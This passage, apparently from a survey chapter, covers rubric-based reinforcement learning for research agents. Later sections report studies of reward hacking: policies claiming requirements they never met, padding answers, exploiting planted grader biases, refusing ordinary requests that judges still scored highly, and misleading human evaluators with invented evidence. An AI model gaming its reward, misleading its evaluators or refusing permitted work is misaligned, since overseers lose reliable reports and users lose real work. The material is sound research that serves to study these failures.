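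Using only the general guidelines or only the specific criteria lowered the score by nine or ten points. This comparison favours the full method, because Claude applied both the guidelines and the criteria in the test. Goel and colleagues also had model judges compare whole plans without the criteria. The judges preferred the full method's plans to those from models trained on general guidelines alone 63.4% of the time, and to those from models trained on specific criteria alone 69.1% of the time. The full method's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out, and they won only 16.2% and 28.6% of these comparisons, respectively, on feasibility.

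Increasing the grader from 4 billion to 30 billion parameters added only 1.6 points, and the run with the larger grader was also twice as long. Filtering the training data made the least difference, at 0.9 points.

Training the policy to imitate the reference plans did the most damage, cutting its score to 3.4%. The reference plans themselves met 24.1% of the criteria, twice as many as the starting model's plans. The policy got better at predicting them, and its loss on unseen reference plans fell from 1.98 to 1.13. But it mostly learned their style, even starting with the same word, and it began to miss requirements stated explicitly in the goal.

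Imitation helped DR Tulu-8B considerably, so this result doesn't show that it is generally harmful. DR Tulu-8B learned from complete examples of research, while the reference plans here were vague summaries by Llama-4-Maverick that left out many important details. Reinforcement learning can use a mediocre reference plan because the grader only refers to it, whereas imitation trains the policy to write like it.

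### Choosing when to stop

The frozen grader's scores kept rising during the main run. Goel and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet grade plans for goals outside the training set, using the same criteria. They used this reference grader's scores to track progress but never as rewards. The two sets of scores rose together until about step 120, then diverged. They chose the version from step 100 as the final model.

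The lists of violated guidelines showed where the graders disagreed. Lack of detail was the most common fault at the start, and training reduced it. After about step 140, the frozen grader still recorded improvement, but Claude didn't, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The frozen grader also judged that the plans were becoming more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude judged that they were becoming less so.

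The best stopping point was step 140 for the medical model and step 200 for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on machine-learning goals, so developers can't simply reuse the stopping point from an earlier run.

### What experts thought of the plans

After training, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the starting model and the trained model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours. Because one annotator in a pilot had used a language model to do the work, the researchers banned this and hid instructions in white text in the guidelines. If anyone pasted the task into a chatbot, these instructions would add a telltale phrase to the answer.

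| Question | Experts who favoured the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes if followed to the letter? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. In the scoring guide, an 8 means a plan has only minor mistakes and can mostly be followed, with some further human insight.

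On goals where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. This is about what a 70% preference would produce, though it sounds more decisive. If each expert independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time on every goal, all three would choose it on about 34 of the 100 goals and all three would reject it on about 3.

The low marks for feasibility matter because nobody carried out the plans. When the experts predicted better outcomes, they assumed someone would follow each plan exactly, but an overworked student might skip half the steps of a complicated one. The frozen grader judged cost and effort poorly, so the reward did little to discourage complicated plans. Goel and colleagues suggest that the people using the plans can filter out unnecessary steps.

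### How well model judges matched the experts

A jury of GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compared the same plans, and its majority vote matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals. This agreement is weak because the experts preferred the trained model on about 70% of goals, so a judge that always chose the trained model would have matched them about as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.297.

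The jury members differed widely in how well they agreed with the experts. Kappa was 0.441 for GPT-5, 0.269 for Gemini and 0.076 for Claude, which agreed with the experts on half the goals. Yet Claude's scores had guided the choice of method and stopping point.

For those decisions, Claude had checked criteria instead of choosing the better plan, but it often disagreed with the experts on criteria too. Claude agreed at least 96% of the time when the experts considered a criterion unmet, but only about a third of the time when they considered it met. This was partly because the experts often accepted a criterion that the plan addressed imperfectly. A very strict grader can still rank training methods correctly, but the experts compared only the starting model and the final one, so their judgements can't confirm the rankings in between.

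The evidence outside machine learning comes entirely from model judges. Training improved scores by a relative 12–22% when a jury of models checked plans against criteria. When the judges instead chose between whole plans, GPT-5 and Gemini chose the trained models' plans more often than not on both medical goals and preprints, but Claude chose them only 29% of the time on each.

The model trained on medical goals also met 15% more criteria on machine-learning goals than the starting model did, so it learned something general about planning, or at least about what makes model graders score a plan highly.

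### Rewarding searches as well as reports

An agent that searches can also fail by finding too little evidence, searching endlessly or using its tools incorrectly. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2026), in *O-Researcher*, added these concerns to the reward. The team started from Qwen-2.5-72B, trained it to imitate about 3,500 examples of research, and then used GRPO with a composite reward:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{quality}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{tools}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

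The quality part of the reward is the average of four scores from a language model, for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. A program computes the other two parts. The format score is zero if the agent leaves a tag unclosed or omits the tag for the final answer.

For the tool score, the program counts searches and opened pages and takes the smaller number, $N$, so an agent has to do both to earn a positive score. The score is 0 up to $N=2$, rises linearly to 1 at $N=8$, and drops to −1 above 8. The table shows three invented reports, assuming that quality also runs from 0 to 1 and the format is correct.

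| Quality | Searches | Pages opened | Tool score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | −1 | 0.36 |

The second report beats the first despite its lower quality, because its agent opened three more pages. Those pages could have been irrelevant, since the formula counts them without considering their content. In the third report, one more search and one more page cut the reward by 0.4, as much as a fall in quality of two-thirds of the scale. (The team rescales the final reward to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order.)

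On DeepResearch Bench, imitation raised the model's score from 33.4 to 46.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5. The benchmark scores the same four qualities as the reward, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from training on the benchmark's own criteria. The reports grew steadily longer during training.

Citations remained a weakness. On the same benchmark, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 44.3% for the starting model to 29.1% after imitation, and recovered only to 32.0% after reinforcement learning. The number of supported citations per report still nearly tripled overall, from 9 to 26. The OPPO team credits the reward with improving factual grounding, but the reward formula has no term for whether a citation supports its claim.

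### Giving credit to each stage of a long run

GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so when a report is poor, training discourages even the excellent searches that went into it. The composite reward doesn't solve this because its parts add up to a single number for the whole run.

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into four stages, with tags marking the start and end of each. In the plan stage, the agent analyses the question and lists what a good answer needs. It then gathers evidence in the research stage, compares the evidence with its list in the review stage, and writes the report in the answer stage. The 8-billion-parameter policy learned this structure by imitating runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

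The policy produces eight runs for each question. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares them and writes criteria for every stage, much as *DR Tulu* does for final reports. The judge then scores each stage of each run from 0 to 1. It never scores against the agent's own list of what the answer needs, so the agent can't raise its score by setting easy goals.

A good plan is valuable mainly because of the work that follows it, so each stage also gets credit for later stages. Its return is a weighted sum of its own score and theirs:

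| Return for | Plan score | Research score | Review score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Research | | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Review | | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer | | | | 1.0 |

Suppose one run has strong research but a weak answer, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four stages, and another run has scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

| | Plan return | Research return | Review return | Answer return |
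|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong research, weak answer | 1.90 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Weak research, strong answer | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.70 |

GRPO then compares the runs one stage at a time. With only these two runs in the group, it would reinforce the first run's planning and searching and the second run's reviewing and writing. A reward based only on the answer would reinforce everything in the second run, including its weaker research.

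The weights are a judgement about how much each stage depends on the others, and different weights could reverse some of these comparisons. The judge can also score an early stage incorrectly. Li and colleagues show mathematically that scoring the stages helps only when the information it adds outweighs the judge's errors.

A test of the idea compared several versions of the model on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each version was trained from the same starting point for 600 steps, which took about eight days on 16 high-end GPUs. Rewarding the stages gave a higher average score than rewarding only the answer. So did a second technique, in which the model also learns to write lessons from its finished runs for use in later attempts, and combining the two worked best.

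The final RubricEM model, after 1,400 steps, averaged 55.5 on the four benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for an earlier version of DR Tulu-8B. Its lead was larger before reinforcement learning, at 49.2 to 46.0. Reinforcement learning raised RubricEM's average by 6.3 points and that of DR Tulu, which trained for 500 more steps, by 7.6. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence for stage rewards than the controlled runs.

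Li and colleagues give no separate rewards for format, citations or tool use, and they keep a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Grading is inexpensive because the judge scores all four stages in a single call. They estimate that their judging costs were 60–70% lower than those of DR Tulu, whose grader scored each criterion separately.

### Giving credit to each search

A research stage can contain ten tool calls, some useful and some wasted. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual searches and page visits. For each criterion in the rubric, a judge keeps a list of the supporting evidence the agent has found so far in the run. When the agent opens a page, the judge gives credit only for evidence not already on the list. A search earns credit when the agent later opens a useful page from its results, and it can earn a little more from the snippets of unopened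 pages.

In the blood-pressure example, the first page that reports the 12,000-patient trial would earn credit, but a news article repeating the result would not. A page showing that the doctors in the smaller trials knew who was taking the drug would earn credit towards a different criterion. *O-Researcher*'s tool score would count all three pages equally.

Zhu and colleagues turn these credits into advantages by comparing each tool call with all the others in the group of runs. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final report. If a weak report has an advantage of −0.5 and one of its page visits has a credit advantage of +1.2, the visit gets a total of +0.7, so training reinforces it. The text of the report still gets −0.5.

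The experiments also started from an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO raised its average on four benchmarks from 52.4 to 58.2, and adding credit for new evidence raised it to 61.7, with gains on all four. The method credits only evidence for criteria already in the rubric, so it needs a good rubric from the start. A page that revealed an important issue missing from the rubric could earn no credit. Unlike RubricEM, the method also doesn't judge the quality of planning or review.

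### Adding criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) keep the frozen copy as grader but start the rubric with a single criterion, such as whether a story has a coherent plot, and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. For each criterion, the reward comes from a tournament among the group's outputs, like the one that trained Scientific Thinker.

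The 100-step interval comes from an experiment that used one criterion at a time. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. With the schedule, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. Adding a KL penalty reduced the win rate on one fiction test from 73.9% to 50.5%, almost no improvement over the starting model.

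The method also worked on medical conversations, but the researchers haven't tested it on research agents. Motwani and colleagues propose training an agent only to find sources at first, then adding the tasks of synthesizing them and finally writing the full report, with new criteria at each stage.

### A procedure for a training run

These studies suggest an order for the main decisions:

1. Choose the questions. Decide whether to take them from users, published papers or another source, and set some aside for testing, preferably including newer ones and some from another field.
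2. Check whether the starting model can do the task at all. If it can't use the tools or follow the format, decide whose work it should imitate first. The examples need to be better than its own output in substance as well as style.
3. Write the criteria. Decide what evidence the writer of the criteria will have, and ask specialists to review a sample for errors and for requirements that exclude other sound approaches.
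4. Choose the grader and decide what it will see that the policy won't. Before training, compare its verdicts with those of experts. Bansal and colleagues did this with about 100 examples.
5. Have the policy produce a group of outputs for each question, and score them. If most groups have identical scores, decide whether to use finer scores or direct comparisons. *O-Researcher* drops questions on which all eight reports score consistently high or consistently low.
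6. Set limits that a program can enforce, such as a maximum length. Decide how large the penalty must be so that extra content can't outweigh it.
7. Decide how to share credit. One reward is adequate for a short plan, but a long run with many searches may need separate credit for its stages or tool calls.
8. Decide whether to use a KL penalty by making short runs with and without one. Judge them with a different grader from the one that supplies the reward, because a policy with fewer restraints will probably score higher on its own reward whether or not its work is better.
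9. Choose a reference grader that agrees with experts, and decide in advance what will end the run. Save versions regularly and compare the two graders on each quality separately, since a rising total can conceal a decline in feasibility.
10. Ask experts to compare the chosen version with the starting model without knowing which is which. Include separate questions about clarity, feasibility and cost. If the new model loses on any of these, decide whether users can tolerate the fault or whether to change the reward and train again.

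## How a model raises its score without improving its work

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the high score. If a grader credits a literature review for an analysis it doesn't contain, training reinforces that review just as if the analysis were there. The result is reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure. The policy is over-optimized when its reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, as happened late in Goel and colleagues' training run on research plans.

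### The rise and fall of true quality

To observe over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs at every stage of training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized a policy against these smaller models.

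The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one formula to each of two ways of optimizing:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training. The policy generates $n$ outputs, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early rise in the gold score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward model's errors lower it.

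For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs, and returns to its starting value of zero at $d = 4$. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much farther for the same gain, so distances aren't comparable between the two methods.

The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

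Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose true quality and noise are both normally distributed and each accounts for half the variation in scores. An output that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Selecting more strongly for high scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. A fall in quality needs another cause, such as a reward model that overrates the unfamiliar outputs the policy has moved toward.

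DPO, the method that trained Yamada and colleagues' agent, uses no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods of this type. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the curve well, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

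$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving the policy farther adds risk but no potential gain. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

That rule applies to reward models trained on comparisons. A language model prompted with a rubric may not have been trained that way, so developers have to measure its errors directly.

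### A grader's errors and a rubric's gaps

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published experiments designed to separate two causes of reward hacking: a grader that credits criteria an answer doesn't meet, and a rubric that omits something important, even though the grader applies it correctly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another, with the same training settings. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used as rewards.

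Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel is also imperfect, with a macro F1 of about 0.80 when Mahmoud and colleagues compared its unanimous rejections with experts' pass-or-fail labels. That is in the range of physicians' agreement with one another on HealthBench.

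The paper's main measure is the exploitation rate, calculated every 25 training steps. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but didn't at the previous check. If the newly credited criteria weigh 10 in total and all three models reject criteria weighing 6.5, the rate is 65%. Counting only new credit shows what training is currently teaching the policy. The rate is conservative because a credit counts as deserved if even one panel model accepts it.

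| | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, end of training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Training with the weak grader did improve the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept climbing. Scores on HealthBench, which was not part of the training, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong grader, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

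The HealthBench decline is better evidence of harm than the exploitation rate, which could rise even if the policy learned no new way to exploit the grader. Once a policy has learned to meet most of the criteria it truly can, it deserves less new credit, so the grader's chance errors make up a larger share of the new credit it receives.

More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

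### Three families of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three families. The examples below are invented and use the review of the blood-pressure drug.

| Family of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the review says |
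|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | States that the two small trials enrolled only severe cases and did not blind their doctors | Mentions the severe cases but not the blinding |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | Concludes that the trials show no benefit in mild cases | Reports the largest trial's result but draws no conclusion about mild cases |
| Matching too loosely | 29% | Explains that unblinded doctors could have biased the results | Discusses bias from patients who left the trials |

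The grader's most common error, a third of all cases, was to pass a criterion when the answer met only one of its two requirements. The grading prompt explicitly required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and at every stage of training. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors less often. Because a member of the panel wrote the descriptions, the analysis could miss weaknesses that the panel shares with the graders.

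For a literature review, the second family may be the most damaging. If a review lists three trial results but omits the conclusion, a capable grader can easily draw it. If the grader then credits the review for that conclusion, the policy earns no extra reward for learning to write it.

### When the grader is right and the answer is worse

Better grading didn't solve the other problem. The reversal mentioned earlier occurred in the medical run with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

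| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than predicting all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence-of-fault criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

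Longer answers contained more claims and more false claims, but meeting more presence criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims. If a tenth of all claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 50 contains five. Under the judges' instructions, one or two errors earn a factual score of 5 and five or more earn a 1, so the longer answer would score four points lower despite having the same error rate.

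The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. So although they had no rubric for the particular question, their standards penalized what training had encouraged. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the errors. They probably account for part of the 78.4%.

The effect was weaker in other tests. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the cases with a clear winner. In science, the model trained with the strong grader won 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric, and its overall rating fell by only 0.31 points. Ratings fell further with the weak grader, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

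### Missing penalties or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance in the criteria as a plausible but unproven cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar reversal but traces much of it to the weighted sum, which lets points from several easy criteria make up for points lost on a crucial one. Suppose a review fails at its main task, explaining why the trials conflict, and loses 5 points. If it gains 6 by adding short remarks on dosage, cost and side effects, its reward still rises.

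The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers on one set of HealthBench questions. Coverage is the score on each question's detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

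The researchers could see the reward's weakness before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

Length alone didn't explain the damage, since cutting the answers by 42% didn't change appropriateness. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only for meeting whole groups of them, appropriateness regained about a third of its loss. This is direct evidence that adding up credit for individual criteria causes part of the harm. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for the rest, because no way of combining criteria can penalize a fault that none of them mentions.

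### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
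3. Remove the rubric and calculate it again for the same answers.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it.

If the average is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw the rubric.

The gap's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91 in each of the four main runs. With the weak graders, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's own score did not reveal this, since it peaked at or near the end of every run.

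The signal works because a model that can see the rubric already writes answers that meet it fairly well before training. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.25, and no version trained with the weak grader scored above 0.38.

But the gap measures progress toward the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving almost to the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

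### How soon a policy finds a weakness

A real grader has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain format or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings in which they trained it.

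Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it began sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in poor ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that ordinary training reinforces whatever accompanies good work, so the policy produces more of it and collects the bonus more often. If the same holds for research reports, a policy would first exaggerate features that good reports do have, such as length and numerous citations.

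The hacking also reduced the model's ability. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

A policy can develop a similar habit when nobody has planted a bias. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions after it had learned to imitate the answers of a teacher that could see the rubrics. Its answers increasingly included claims to meet the requirements without the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of them. When the same grader marked the flagged answers again with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

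One answer with a perfect score stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and covered the full derivation, but it didn't include the derivation. Research reports are prone to the same fault, because a sentence such as "this review weighs the quality of each study" closely resembles a grading criterion even if the review never does so.

### Outputs that also misled the reference grader

Researchers usually detect hacking by comparing the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that growth in the gap between the two scores matters more than its size, because a training grader that overrates every answer by the same amount creates a gap but can't make it widen during training. The study also tracks the "overclaim fraction", the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger grader rejects. These comparisons fail if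 the policy finds outputs that mislead both graders.

That happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a strong model's scores were treated as the true quality. The model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies on everyday requests for up to 1,200 steps.

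Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum reward from them, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave those policies followed the familiar rise and fall. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made the 14-billion-parameter judge agree with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often, but policies trained with that judge still hacked the reward.

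The scores gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters rose throughout training, slowly at first and then suddenly faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. When the researchers read 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that made the judge approve anyway, even though its training was a success by the usual test of rising scores. In one output, it refused an ordinary request for a short essay, and gpt-oss-120b gave that output the top score.

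The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, it preferred this policy's output to the baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the behaviour, but this did not work. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

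The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the resulting policies misled only the judges they were trained with. This may be because a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the original model.

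Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this problem, which the researchers found by reading the outputs. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, at 0.86 compared with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A reference panel of models from several companies may be harder to mislead than one model, but GPT-4.1's verdicts show that a judge from a different developer can be misled by the same outputs.

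### Training on approval can mislead people

Human judges can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people checked work a model produced before and after reinforcement learning on rewards meant to imitate human approval. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts.

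Training raised human approval of the model's answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often they were right. Its wrong answers became more convincing. On the reading task, with a reward model built for that task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. On the programming task, the share they accepted rose by 18.3 points. Evaluators reported that the model defended wrong answers about the stories with selective or invented evidence.

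The size of this effect is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the training program cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

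Their full account, on ICLR Blogposts, describes rerunning one version of the experiment. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer policy that could read it, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, where the code had also truncated about a third of the problems. They accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the published effects are inflated.

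Their criticism makes the experiment less relevant to well-designed training and more relevant to badly designed training for research reports. A grader that is given a report without its sources, like Ning and colleagues' grader for insight, is much like a reward model that was never given the story. If a policy's searches fail to find the evidence it needs, it can be in a similar position to the policy in the experiment.

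*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims had also become more common.

### From short answers to long reports

None of these hacking studies trained an agent to search and write long reports with citations. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies answered from memory in at most 2,000 tokens, and each configuration ran only once. The field also makes a large difference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies compared trained and untrained models without a rubric.

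| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The judges agreed that training had harmed the medical answers and improved the writing. In science, the field closest to a literature review, they disagreed almost completely. The medical result therefore suggests that training could harm research reports too, but it is not enough to predict that it will.

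Errors in grading individual criteria seem the most likely to carry over, because the mix of these errors was the same in medicine and science. They could be more frequent in long reports, where a grader has more text in which to find a passage that nearly meets a criterion.

The concern about lost concision applies less clearly to research tasks. A worried parent needs one clear instruction, but someone who asks for a literature review expects wide coverage and may welcome three times as much text. The extra text can still make the main finding hard to spot. Higher rubric scores don't always require longer answers. On ResearchQA's scholarly questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Wang, Shi and colleagues matched GPT-5's score at a similar length, even though the grader had to quote text from the answer to support its verdicts on content.

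Research agents also train on different rewards from the medical policies. Zhu and colleagues and *DR Tulu* both supplement the rubric score with smaller rewards for citations, format and searching. The citation reward discourages unsupported claims, an incentive missing from the medical policies' training, but a policy can exploit this reward too.

Long reports are also harder for people to check than the answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where each question covered one passage of about 5,000 tokens and had only two possible answers.

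## Correcting the reward during training

Once a policy starts to exploit its reward, stopping the run prevents further damage but also any further improvement. Developers can instead correct the reward and keep training. The most direct way is to show an expert the policy's current outputs and use the expert's comments to fix the grader.

### Going back to the expert

Experts can't score the tens of thousands of outputs that a training run produces, but they can review a small share of them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a cycle that uses expert time sparingly:

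1. Train the policy against an inexpensive grader until the expert's scores begin to fall.
2. Stop, and have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
3. Use the critiques to update the grader, then resume training.

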